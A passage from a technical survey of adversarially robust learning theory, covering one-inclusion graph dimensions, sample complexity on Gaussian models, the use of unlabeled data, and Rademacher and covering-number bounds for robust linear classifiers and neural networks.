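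This fails with an adversary, because the learner receives a perturbed input z and doesn't know which x it came from. Two perturbations of the same x lead to different graphs, whose edge directions may give different predictions. The global one-inclusion graph avoids this by including all datasets in a single graph.

- Its vertices are the datasets of n labelled examples, with repeats allowed, on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors.
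- An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples, (x, +1) and (x′, −1), have a common perturbation z. Every such z gives an edge of its own, marked with z.

For a small graph, take two copies of the touching intervals and keep only the inputs 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. H has four classifiers, one for each way of labeling the points 1 and 11. They can be robustly correct on four examples, namely 0 and 10 with label +1 and 2 and 12 with label −1. For n = 2 there are eight datasets. Four of them repeat a single example and have no edges. The other four combine one example from each copy and form a square:

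{0, 10} – {0, 12} – {2, 12} – {2, 10} – {0, 10}

The edge between {0, 10} and {0, 12} is marked with the point 11. A learner that has seen only the example at 0 and then receives 11 cannot tell whether the adversary moved 10 or 12. If all the edges point the same way around the square, one edge leaves each dataset, and the learner fails one of each dataset's two tests.

In larger graphs, one example can have many edges, for different perturbations z and different partners x′. One outgoing edge is enough to cause a robust error, so the adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of examples with at least one outgoing edge, rather than the number of edges.

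An orientation is a choice of direction for every edge, and each orientation defines a learner. Given n − 1 training examples and a test input z, the learner works as follows.

1. List every labelled example (x, y) with z in U(x) on which some classifier in H can be robustly correct while also being robustly correct on the training set.
2. If all the listed examples have the same label, predict that label.
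3. If both labels occur, an edge marked z joins each positive candidate to each negative one. If all of these edges point towards some candidate, predict its label. This can't happen for candidates of both labels, because the edge between them points only one way.
4. In all other cases, predict +1.

If no edge leaves the example (x, y) in a dataset, the learner trained on the other n − 1 examples predicts y at every z in U(x). The number of failed tests on a dataset is therefore at most its adversarial out-degree, and the learner's average robust risk is at most the largest adversarial out-degree in the graph divided by n.

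### Within a factor of four of the best learner

The best orientation minimizes the largest adversarial out-degree. Montasser and colleagues proved that the learner defined by this orientation, given 2n − 1 examples, has a worst-case average robust risk at most four times that of any other learner given n examples. This holds for every H and every U in the realizable setting. The proof uses the other learner to direct the edges of the graph on datasets of size 2n.

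1. Take a dataset of 2n examples and train the rival on n random draws from it, with replacement. For each example, consider the probability that the rival makes a robust error on it, given that the draws missed it.
2. If this probability is below 1/2, direct all edges of that example towards the dataset. Two neighbouring datasets never both claim the edge between them. They differ only in the example that the draws missed, so the rival's output has the same distribution in both cases. At the shared point z, it disagrees with one of the two labels with probability at least 1/2.
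3. The adversarial out-degree is at most the number of examples whose probability is 1/2 or more, which is at most twice the sum of the probabilities. The draws miss any given example at least half the time, so this sum is at most 2 · 2n times the rival's robust risk.

The adversarial out-degree is therefore at most 8n times the rival's risk. Dividing by 2n gives the factor of 4, and the best orientation does at least as well.

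### A dimension that is finite exactly when learning is possible

The same graph yields a dimension, written g below. It is the largest n for which the graph on datasets of size n has a finite part where every orientation leaves some dataset with adversarial out-degree at least n/3. H is robustly learnable with respect to U exactly when g is finite. If n is larger than g, some orientation keeps every adversarial out-degree at or below n/3, so n − 1 examples give an average robust risk of at most 1/3, which boosting can then reduce to ε. The realizable sample complexity is at least of order g/ε and at most of order

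(g·log²(g/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

In the agnostic setting the upper bound has ε² in place of ε in the denominators.

For n copies of the touching intervals, the datasets with one example from each copy form a cube with 2^n vertices and n·2^(n−1) edges. However the edges are oriented, the average out-degree is n/2, so some vertex has out-degree at least n/2. This holds for every n, so g is infinite. Any n robustly shattered inputs produce the same kind of cube, so g is at least the robust shattering dimension. When H contains every classifier and U(x) is the whole space, the shared examples already determine the label for n ≥ 2, so the graph has no edges and g is at most 1.

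Such a dimension was not guaranteed to exist. In 2019 Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš and others presented a statistical learning problem that no VC-type dimension can characterize. Montasser and colleagues checked that g satisfies that work's formal definition of a dimension. However, g is difficult to calculate because one has to rule out every orientation.

### Learners that see U only at the training points

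Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it is given H and the perturbation sets of its training examples but no other information about U. Adversarial training and the 2019 boosting learner are local. The two 2026 bagging learners are also local, since they use U only to run RERM on training examples and to count robust errors on them. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over randomly perturbed copies of it, is not local because it uses the perturbation set at test time.

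A local learner can fail where another learner needs no data at all. For every whole number i, let there be inputs x_i⁺, x_i⁻ and z_i. Every classifier in H labels x_i⁺ positive and x_i⁻ negative, and H contains all possible labelings of the inputs z_i. For each i, a coin toss decides whether the adversary can move x_i⁺ to z_i or x_i⁻ to z_i, but never both. (The perturbation set of z_i contains all three inputs, so no classifier in H is robustly correct there.)

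A learner that knows U(x) for every input x gives each z_i the label of the one input whose perturbation set contains it. The resulting classifier belongs to H and has zero robust risk under every realizable distribution. The graph has no edges, because no two examples with opposite labels share a perturbation.

Let P be uniform over the 6n correctly labelled inputs x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ with i up to 3n, and give a local learner n examples. For at least 2n of the 3n values of i, the learner has seen neither input and has to guess the label of z_i. Half of these guesses are wrong on average, and each wrong guess causes a robust error on one of the two inputs. The average robust risk is therefore at least (2/3)·(1/2)·(1/2) = 1/6. So for each local learner and each n, some fixed outcome of the coin tosses gives an average robust risk of at least 1/6.

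This is consistent with the success of bagging, which requires a finite d. Here d is infinite because H shatters all the inputs z_i. If we keep only the first 3n values of i, then d = 3n and bagging succeeds once its sample is a sufficiently large multiple of d. The same calculation shows that a local learner with n examples can still have an average risk of 1/6. So even when d is finite, local learners may need on the order of d examples for a problem that can be solved without any data if the learner knows U.

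The perturbation sets in this proof are irregular, because knowing one value of i does not help to predict another. When U(x) is a ball of known radius, the designer of a learner knows U everywhere, and the theorem does not show that being local is a disadvantage for adversarial training.

The table compares the examples so far. For the class with private inputs, every ball contains points that every classifier in H labels positive, so no classifier in H can be robustly correct on a negative example. In the realizable setting, all examples are therefore positive, and the all-positive classifier is correct without any training data.

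| Class and perturbation sets | d | D | Robust shattering dimension | Examples needed, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all classifiers, U(x) is the whole space | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| halfspaces, adversary controls all but p features | infinite | finite | p | of order p for fixed ε and δ |
| touching intervals | infinite | infinite | infinite | no number is enough |
| private inputs | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0, if improper |
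| z_i reachable from one side only | infinite | infinite | 0 | 0, if U is known everywhere |

### Three conjectures

Montasser and colleagues made three conjectures in their 2022 paper, one of which was that g is at most a constant times d for every U. At the time, the best general bound was of order d·d*, up to logarithms. The 2026 bounds of order d/ε imply the conjecture, because the sample complexity is at least of order g/ε.

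Hanneke and Shaeiri's leave-one-out bound also gives a direct proof. For an edge marked z, we run binomial bagging on the n − 1 examples that the two datasets share and direct the edge towards the dataset whose label agrees with the vote at z. An edge leaves an example only if the vote trained without that example mislabels one of its perturbations. Such mistakes occur for at most 60d examples in any dataset, so the adversarial out-degree is at most 60d for every n, and g is at most 180d.

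Another conjecture is that a simpler dimension, the full-degree dimension, determines the sample complexity up to factors that depend only on ε and δ. This dimension is the largest n for which the graph on datasets of size n has a finite part where every example of every dataset has at least one edge. It equals the VC dimension when U(x) = {x}. Its definition involves no orientations, so a lower bound on it should be easier to verify. Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed the conjecture as a direction for future research in September 2026.

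The remaining conjecture is that the robust shattering dimension can stay bounded while g grows without limit, and so does not determine learnability. It is motivated by learning with more than two labels, where the analogous Natarajan dimension corresponds to cubes in a one-inclusion graph. Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the Natarajan dimension does not characterize learnability when there are infinitely many labels. The dimension that does is based on structures in which, as in a cube, every vertex has a neighbour in every direction. The full-degree dimension uses the same kind of structure for robust learning. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, described the question about the robust shattering dimension as unresolved in June 2024.

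### Learners that a computer can run

There may be no program that computes the learner built from the best orientation. The graph being oriented is usually infinite, and the proof that a finite g suffices uses a selection principle that shows the orientation exists but gives no procedure for finding it. Computable PAC (CPAC) learning requires the learner to be a program that outputs classifiers a program can evaluate.

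Gourdeau and colleagues introduced the robust version of computable PAC (CPAC) learnability. They found that some classes are both CPAC learnable without an adversary and robustly learnable by an arbitrary function, but still not robustly learnable by a program.

They also found that a program can sometimes learn robustly even though no program can evaluate the robust loss. The first example in this section shows how. Let H contain every classifier on the whole numbers that a program can compute, and let U(x) be all the whole numbers. No program can decide, for every h in H, whether h labels some number negative, so the robust loss on a positive example is not computable. In the realizable setting, the learner only has to read the label of one training example and output the constant classifier with that label.

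Gourdeau and colleagues define a computable version of the robust shattering dimension and prove that its finiteness is necessary but not sufficient for robust CPAC learning. They suggest that this result may help settle the corresponding conjecture about the original dimension.

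## Why can robust learning need more data on a particular distribution, and can unlabeled data supply it?

In the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. On a particular distribution, however, it can need many more, because ordinary learning may be far easier there than in its worst case while robust learning remains fairly hard.

### Two Gaussian clouds

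The best-known example comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is x = y·μ + σ·g, where μ is an unknown vector with N coordinates and length √N, and g is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate. A typical coordinate of μ therefore has size 1, while σ is a small constant times N^(1/4). The adversary can shift each coordinate of x by up to r.

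One example is enough for ordinary learning. The learner sets its weights to w = y·x and labels a new input by the sign of w·x. If N = 10^8, σ = 50, and every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) on a new example averages 10^8, with a standard deviation of about σ²√N = 2.5·10^7. The learner makes a mistake only when the margin falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens about three times in 100,000.

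The adversary can reduce this margin by r times the sum of the absolute weights. These weights are almost pure noise, with an average size of about 40. With r = 1/4, the adversary can subtract ten times the average margin, so the classifier fails on virtually every input. Averaging y·x over n examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n, and the robust risk here falls below 1% after about 120 examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that on the order of r²√N examples are enough in general, when r is at most 1/4 and not too close to zero.

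### Why no learner can avoid the cost

They also proved that every learner needs at least on the order of

r²√N / log N

examples. With fewer, its average robust risk is at least (1 − 1/N)/2, about as bad as giving every input the same label.

The proof treats μ as a draw from a standard Gaussian. Given n examples, the best estimate of μ is a vector m. A fresh positive input then follows a Gaussian centred at m, and a fresh negative input follows a Gaussian of the same shape centred at −m. The adversary subtracts m from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Both kinds of input now have the same distribution, so the perturbed input gives no information about the label.

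The adversary can do this only if no coordinate of m exceeds r in absolute value. Each coordinate of m is Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the N coordinates is about √(2·log N) times that standard deviation. The largest coordinate stays below r until n reaches the order of r²σ²/log N, where σ² is of order √N. For N = 10^8, σ = 50 and r = 1/4, every learner with four examples has an average robust risk of at least 48%.

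This argument applies to every algorithm, including bagging, regardless of computing power. The adversary does not need to know the classifier, because the shift by m works against every classifier.

### Agreement with the worst-case theorem

A halfspace separates the two clouds, and halfspaces on N coordinates have VC dimension N + 1, so both ordinary and robust learning need on the order of N/ε examples in the worst case. For N = 10^8 and ε = 0.01, that is 10^10, far more than either the single example or the 120 in the Gaussian model. Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast their theorem with the Gaussian result, which they call distribution-specific. The distributions that make ordinary learning hard, such as d shattered points with random labels, are quite different from the Gaussian model.

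The number of extra examples that robust learning needs also depends on the kind of classifier the learner may use. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every input coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label's pattern slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √N/log N examples to withstand perturbations of a size that some linear classifier can resist. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation with r < 1, so it needs only one example for robust learning too.

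Experiments on images were consistent with this contrast. A rounding layer greatly reduced the data that networks needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Networks also needed many more training images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same ordinary accuracy. The best robust accuracy almost always came from adversarial training, so the experiments can't show whether robust accuracy was limited by a shortage of data or by a weakness of that method.

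Later work found the exact rate for Gaussian data. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, use an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio a, which measures how far apart the two cloud centres remain, relative to the noise, after the adversary has moved them towards each other. They proved that the smallest achievable excess robust risk is of order

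e^(−(1/8 + o(1))·a²) · N/n,

where o(1) stands for a vanishing term, and they gave an efficient learner that attains it. The result covers perturbations bounded in any of the usual ℓp norms. If the adversary reduces the ratio from 6 to 4, the exponential factor grows by e^2.5, so the learner needs about 12 times as many examples for the same excess risk, ignoring the o(1) term. The dependence on N and n is the same with and without an adversary.

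### Self-training

A robust classifier must give typical inputs the same label as the points near them, and a learner can check this without knowing the true labels. In 2019, several groups independently showed that the additional data robust learning needs in the Gaussian model can be unlabeled.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) set the noise variance to σ² = √(N·n₀), so that n₀ labeled examples give an ordinary risk of at most 1/3. They analysed self-training, in which one classifier labels data used to train the next.

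1. Average y·x over the n₀ labeled examples to get a first set of weights.
2. Use these weights to predict a label for every unlabeled input.
3. Average the products of predicted label and input to get the final weights.

If r²√(N/n₀) exceeds a certain constant, n₀ labeled examples and 288·r²√(N·n₀) unlabeled inputs bring the average robust risk down to 0.001. With labeled data alone, 4·r²√(N·n₀) examples are enough. For N = 10^8, n₀ = 100 and r = 1/4, these formulas give 100 labeled examples and 1.8 million unlabeled inputs, or 25,000 labeled examples alone.

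Self-training succeeds even if up to a third of the predicted labels are wrong. The final weights equal a multiple of μ plus averaged noise. The multiple is the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones, and it is at least 1/6 with high probability. Wrong labels shorten the component along μ without changing its direction, and the noise averages out as the number of inputs grows.

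In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the original noise level, with one label and on the order of r²√N unlabeled inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also found that, in a Gaussian mixture, unlabeled data makes robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning.

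The unlabeled inputs have to come from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues considered the case where only a fraction α of them are relevant, meaning that they carry some signal. The learner then needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and so 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If half the data is irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many inputs in total.

### The CIFAR-10 results of 2019

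Both groups applied the idea to neural networks, replacing the last step with adversarial training on the predicted labels. The adversary could shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images from a large web collection to the 50,000 labeled images of CIFAR-10. Their network correctly classified 62.5% of test images under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, the best earlier method, which penalizes changes in a network's prediction near each training input. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training without adversarial training had 0% robust accuracy.

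Uesato and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabeled ones. The unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 32.5% to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% they reached with all the labels. With extra images from the web, they raised the best published result against a stronger attack from 52.58% to 56.30%. Carmon and colleagues found that, on photographs of house numbers, restoring the true labels of the added images improved robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

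These figures are historical, and later methods train on synthetic images instead. The figures are also only upper bounds on robustness, since a stronger attack may find errors that these attacks missed. The comparison between labeled and unlabeled data is more informative because both networks were tested with the same attack.

### How many labels does an arbitrary distribution need?

The Gaussian theorems depend on the shape of the two class distributions. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) dropped all assumptions about the distribution and found that one dimension determines how many labels are needed, while a larger one bounds the total amount of data needed.

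The number of labels depends on the whole-set shattering dimension, written v here, which counts how many entire perturbation sets H can label in every combination. In the realizable setting, a learner needs on the order of

(v + log(1/δ))/ε

labels, up to logarithmic factors, even if it has unlimited unlabeled data. The labeled and unlabeled examples together must number at least on the order of s/ε, where s is the robust shattering dimension. It is enough to have as many unlabeled inputs as an agnostic robust learner would need with labels.

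The touching intervals from the previous section show how v and s can differ. Every classifier in H labels the input 0 positive and the input 2 negative, and they disagree only about the point 1, which the adversary can reach from both. The learner already knows the labels of 0 and 2, so v = 0. It needs to find out whether the distribution generates 0 or 2, and an unlabeled example shows which. With m copies of the arrangement, s = m, so a learner without labels still needs a number of inputs proportional to m. Without an adversary, v and s both equal the VC dimension d, so unlabeled examples can't replace labeled ones in this way.

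Halfspaces behave similarly. If inputs have length at most 1 and the adversary can move them by a Euclidean distance of up to r, then v is of order 1/r², however large N is. But s is at least N. To show this, place N points in general position on a hyperplane through the origin, and let each be the point where two perturbation balls touch, one on either side of the hyperplane. Tilting the hyperplane by a small angle θ can move it above some of these points and below the others, by distances proportional to θ. The tilt brings it closer to the balls by only about rθ²/2, so for small θ it stays clear of the balls it must avoid. For r = 0.1 and N = 3,072, v is about 100 and s is at least 3,072.

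### The algorithm step by step

The learner of Attias and colleagues follows the same plan as self-training.

1. Replace each h in H by a partial classifier. It gives x the label h(x) if h is constant on U(x), and otherwise returns a third value that always counts as a mistake. The new class has VC dimension v.
2. Learn this class from the labeled examples, with an ordinary risk of at most ε/3. ERM can fail on partial classifiers, so this step uses a special learner that Alon and colleagues published in 2021. Call the result h₁.
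3. Label the unlabeled inputs with h₁.
4. Run an agnostic robust learner for H on these inputs and output the result, h₂.

The classifier h₁ is accurate on unperturbed inputs but may fail under attack. The best classifier in H makes no robust errors against the true labels, so against the labels predicted by h₁ it errs only where h₁ is wrong, which happens with probability at most ε/3. The agnostic learner adds at most ε/3 to this error, and switching back to the true labels adds at most another ε/3, so the robust risk of h₂ is at most ε.

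The learned classifier may lie outside H. For some classes this is unavoidable, because proper learners fail on the private-input construction even when they receive unlabeled data. However, a proper learner suffices if it knows exactly which inputs can occur. It discards every classifier in H that changes its label within U(x) for some possible input x, then runs ERM on the rest.

### Noisy labels

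In the agnostic setting, let η be the best robust risk in H. The same algorithm needs on the order of v/ε² labels, up to logarithms, but only guarantees a robust risk of 3η + ε. The factor of 3 arises because the classifier h₁ may have an ordinary risk of about η. The best member of H can therefore have a robust risk of up to 2η against h₁'s predicted labels, and switching back to the true labels adds another η. If η is 5%, the guarantee is 15% plus ε.

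A learner needs on the order of s/ε² labels to guarantee η + ε, even if it knows the distribution of the inputs exactly. In the touching-interval example, suppose that 0 and 2 occur equally often and that some of their labels are wrong. The point 1 should then get the label of whichever input has fewer wrong labels, and the learner needs labels to tell which one. Attias and colleagues proved that, for some classes, no learner with only on the order of v labels can guarantee a factor below 3/2 in front of η. They left open what factor between 3/2 and 3 is best possible.

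### Seeing the test inputs

A learner may also receive the unlabeled data in perturbed form. In the transductive setting of *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), the adversary perturbs n test inputs, and the learner sees the whole batch before it predicts and only has to label those inputs. The adversary knows the learner and all the data, and may also perturb the n training inputs, but not their labels.

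The learner searches H for a classifier that satisfies two conditions. For each training input z, it must give the correct label to every x that the adversary could have moved to z. For each test input z, it must give the same label to z and to every x that the adversary could have moved there. It then labels the batch with this classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors on the batch is at most

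(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.5%.

The proof relies on the second condition. The learner never sees the original test input x, but x is one of the inputs that could have been perturbed into z, so the learner's classifier gives x and z the same label. Every error on a perturbed input is therefore also an error on the original one. The rest of the proof is the two-sample argument used for RERM, with the test batch as the second sample. It counts ordinary labelings of the 2n original inputs instead of robust error patterns, and H produces at most about (2n)^d of them.

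In return, the guarantee uses a stricter benchmark, which requires a classifier in H that is constant on all inputs sharing a perturbation with x. For balls of radius r, that means zero robust risk at radius 2r. In the earlier threshold example, many cuts have zero robust risk at r = 0.5, but none do at 2r = 1, because the negative point at 1 and the positive point at 3 can both move to 2. The realizable guarantee therefore doesn't apply. In the agnostic setting, the error is at most twice the best robust risk at radius 2r, plus a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

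This learner labels the batch as some classifier in H would, although proper learning can be impossible when the learner must commit to a classifier in advance. It only has to label the batch, so it can always replace its labels with the nearest ones that a classifier in H produces. In the realizable setting, this at most doubles the error.

In ordinary learning, one can turn a transductive learner into an inductive one by mixing each test input with unlabeled training inputs. In robust learning, this would require perturbed versions of the training inputs, which the learner does not have. If the learner used the original inputs instead, the adversary could focus on the single test input. In the transductive setting, by contrast, the adversary must find one set of perturbations that causes errors across the whole batch.

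### After the 2026 bounds

The semi-supervised and transductive papers both presented their linear dependence on d as an improvement on the 2019 boosting bound. Bagging now has a better guarantee than the transductive learner, because its bound has no logarithm and its benchmark is at radius r instead of 2r. Bagging can also handle a batch by labeling each input separately.

The algorithm of Attias and colleagues improves when the learner in its last step improves. The best member of H has a robust risk of at most ε/3 on the predicted labels, so by the refined agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri, order (d + log(1/δ))/ε unlabeled inputs suffice, down from order d·d*/ε up to logarithms. The table gives the updated counts, omitting constants and the terms in δ.

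| Learner | Labels | Unlabeled inputs | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| bagging, realizable | d/ε | none | ε |
| semi-supervised, realizable | v/ε, up to logarithms | d/ε | ε |
| semi-supervised, agnostic | v/ε², up to logarithms | d/ε² | 3η + ε |
| transductive, zero risk possible at radius 2r | d/ε, up to logarithms | the same number of test inputs | ε on the test batch |

The saving in labels remains under the new bounds, since v can be 0 while d and s are arbitrarily large. The transductive learner still tolerates perturbed training inputs, which the bagging theorems do not cover. It also searches for a single classifier, whereas bagging may need a number of RERM runs that is exponential in d. The transductive learner's bound still holds with d replaced by a smaller dimension that depends on the perturbation sets. When H contains every classifier and the adversary can replace any input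 with any other, d is infinite but this dimension is 1.

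## What do margin and norm bounds say about linear models and neural networks?

Halfspaces have the same adversarial VC dimension at every radius, and the VC dimension of neural networks usually grows with the number of weights. Neither fact helps explain the gaps between training and test accuracy that practitioners see. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an adversarially trained network with about 96% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on perturbed test images. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity depend on how large the weights and inputs are instead of how many there are.

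### Fitting random signs

Give each of the n training examples a random sign σ_i, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a class of loss functions is the average, over the signs, of the largest value that

(1/n)·Σ σ_i·(loss on example i)

takes over the class. A single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones has complexity 1/2, because some member has loss 1 on exactly the examples with a positive sign.

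If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

risk ≤ training loss + 2·(Rademacher complexity) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Adversarial Rademacher complexity replaces each loss by its largest value over U(x_i). The inequality then bounds the robust risk, since the worst-case loss is still between 0 and 1. The ordinary and adversarial complexities can differ greatly. For the class with private inputs, the ordinary loss is zero on all the chosen examples, so the ordinary complexity is 0, but the class produces every robust error pattern, so its adversarial complexity is 1/2.

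A bound can make use of small weights only if the loss changes gradually. For a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x), the robust margin on (x, y) is the smallest value of y·f(z) over z in U(x). The ramp loss is 1 when this margin is zero or less, 0 when it is at least γ, and decreases linearly in between. Its slope is at most 1/γ in size, so the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the margins. The robust risk is then at most the share of training examples with a robust margin below γ, plus 2/γ times the adversarial complexity of the margins, plus the term in δ.

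### The linear case

For a linear score f(x) = w·x, the adversary's best move is the same as against a halfspace.

1. That move lowers the margin y(w·x) by r times the dual norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights for pixel shifts and the Euclidean length of w for Euclidean perturbations.
2. The signed average of the robust margins is therefore w·u − r·v·(dual norm of w), where u is the average of σ_i·y_i·x_i and v is the average of the signs.
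3. The largest value of this expression over w is at most the largest value of w·u plus the largest value of the second part. The first of these averages to the ordinary complexity.
4. When v is positive, the second part is largest at w = 0. When v is negative, it is at most r·|v|·Λ, where Λ is the largest dual norm in the class. Since |v| averages at most 1/√n and v is equally likely to have either sign, this part contributes at most rΛ/(2√n).

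The result is

adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + rΛ/(2√n).

In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) proved this for perturbations in any of the usual norms. They also proved that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one and at least rΛ/(2√(2n)), so the formula is right up to a constant factor. Yin and colleagues had proved matching bounds for pixel shifts two years earlier.

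### When the extra term grows with √N

The size of Λ depends on which norm of w the class limits. If the adversary shifts pixels and the class contains all w of Euclidean length at most W, the sum of the absolute weights is largest when all weights are equal in magnitude, which gives Λ = W√N. If the class instead limits the sum of the absolute weights to W, then Λ = W and the extra term does not depend on N. Under Euclidean perturbations, limiting the Euclidean length is enough to avoid this dependence. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the dual norm of the weights.

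For CIFAR-10 images, N = 3,072 and the usual radius is r = 8/255, so r√N is about 1.74. With W = 1, the extra term is 0.87/√n. The ordinary complexity is at most the typical length of an input divided by √n. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and have a root mean square of 0.5, an image has length 27.7. The adversary then adds only about 3% to the complexity, because the length of an image also grows with √N. The extra term would exceed the ordinary one only if r were more than about twice the typical size of a coordinate.

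The adversary weakens the guarantee mainly by reducing margins. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.256/γ + 0.018 to the share of training examples with a robust margin below γ. To keep this addition at 0.1, γ must be about 3.1. If the weights are spread evenly over the pixels, the adversary removes 1.74 from every margin, so an unperturbed image needs a margin of 4.9. Without an adversary, 3.0 would be enough, so nearly all of the increase comes from the lost margin. A classifier that relies on few pixels loses less margin.

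Yin and colleagues tested the prediction about weights on linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values reduced the gap between robust training and test error, and the gap widened as the number of input coordinates grew. Their lower bound on complexity applies only to uniform convergence, which robust learning does not always require.

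### Why the maximum breaks the layer-by-layer argument

A network with l layers computes its score by multiplying the input by a weight matrix, applying a simple function such as the ReLU to each coordinate, and repeating this for each layer. One classical proof bounds the complexity of an l-layer network by that of an (l − 1)-layer network times the norm of the last matrix, then applies the same argument to each earlier layer until it reaches the input. The proof works because every step uses the same n inputs.

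The input an adversary chooses depends on the whole network. Suppose there is a single input coordinate with x = 0 and r = 1, and the first layer has two units that output max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0). If the last layer gives the first unit weight −1 and the second weight 0, the adversary lowers the score most by moving to z = 1. With these weights swapped, the adversary moves to z = −1. The first layer is the same in both networks, but the input it receives depends on the last layer. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, identify this dependence as the main obstacle for deep networks.

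The other classical proof uses covering numbers. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list at all n inputs. The class then behaves almost like a finite class, and the logarithm of the list's length determines the bound. The obstacle is again that two networks that are close at the training inputs have different worst perturbations.

### Replacing the maximum with something simpler

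One way around the obstacle is to replace the worst-case loss with a surrogate that contains no maximum over z. For networks with one hidden layer and pixel shifts, Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation, which gives a computable upper bound on how far the adversary can change the scores. If the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer is bounded, their result depends on N only logarithmically. Because the relaxation is an upper bound, the theorem bounds the robust risk, but it uses the surrogate's training error, which may be much larger than the robust training error.

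*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) bounds a neural network's adversarial risk by transforming the network. Its tree transformation lets the adversary choose a separate perturbation for every path from the input to the output. This adversary is at least as strong as the real one, so the risk of the transformed network is an upper bound on the original network's adversarial risk. Each first-layer computation becomes a linear problem with a known solution, and the adversary adds a term of order 1/√n to the ordinary bound.

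However, the transformed adversary can be stronger than the real one. If both units in the small network above have weight −1, the score is −|z|. The real adversary can lower the score from 0 to −1, while the transformed adversary can lower it to −2 by sending z = 1 to the first unit and z = −1 to the second.

Gao and Wang (2021) use the loss under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one step along the gradient of the loss. This surrogate can underestimate the worst-case loss, because a single step may miss the worst perturbation. A bound on the FGSM risk therefore does not guarantee robustness to a stronger attack.

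### Covering the perturbed class

In 2020, Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss itself for networks with one hidden layer. Compared with the linear case, their general bound has an extra factor of about √(3.6·N·m), where m is the number of hidden units. With N = 3,072 and m = 100, this factor exceeds 1,000.

Two years later, Xiao and colleagues gave the first bound for the robust loss of networks of any depth. Their proof compares two networks at a single input. Let f and f′ have robust margins M and M′ on the same example, with M at least as large as M′, and let z′ be the perturbation at which f′ reaches M′. At z′, the margin of f is at least M, so

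M − M′ ≤ y·f(z′) − y·f′(z′).

Both networks on the right receive the same input z′, which Xiao and colleagues call an intermediate adversarial example. So if the two networks are close at every input in U(x), their robust margins are also close.

It remains to list enough networks to come close to all of them. A layer of width h has up to h² weights, and a list of matrices that comes close to every allowed one has a logarithm of order h². The complexity involves the square root of this logarithm, which produces a factor h. The bound is of order

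(B + r)·h·√(l·log l)·M_1·…·M_l / √n,

where B limits the size of the inputs and M_j the Frobenius norm of the jth matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

Mustafa and colleagues (2022) covered the perturbation set U(x) instead of the weights. They replaced U(x) with a fine grid and treated each grid point as an extra training input. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to the input dimension N, so the bound gains a factor that depends on N.

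*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removed both factors, up to logarithms. Let a be the sum of the absolute weights in a matrix. The matrix is then a weighted average of matrices with a single nonzero entry, equal to a or −a. Averaging k of these, drawn at random, approximates the matrix with error of order a/√k, up to a logarithm. The approximation holds at every input of bounded length, so it does not matter which perturbation the adversary chooses. A layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 units has only 2·3,072² possible single-entry matrices, so each draw adds about 17 to the logarithm of the length of the list of possible approximations. For a list that covers all the weights, that logarithm is of order 9.4 million.

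The resulting bound on the robust generalization gap has the same form as the bound Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017 for the ordinary gap, except that it uses the length of the longest perturbed input instead of the longest original input. For images of length 27.7, pixel shifts increase this length to at most 29.4, or by at most 6%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical. The gaps themselves can still differ, because these are only upper bounds. The bounds can explain the large robust gaps only if robustly trained networks have larger weight norms or smaller margins.

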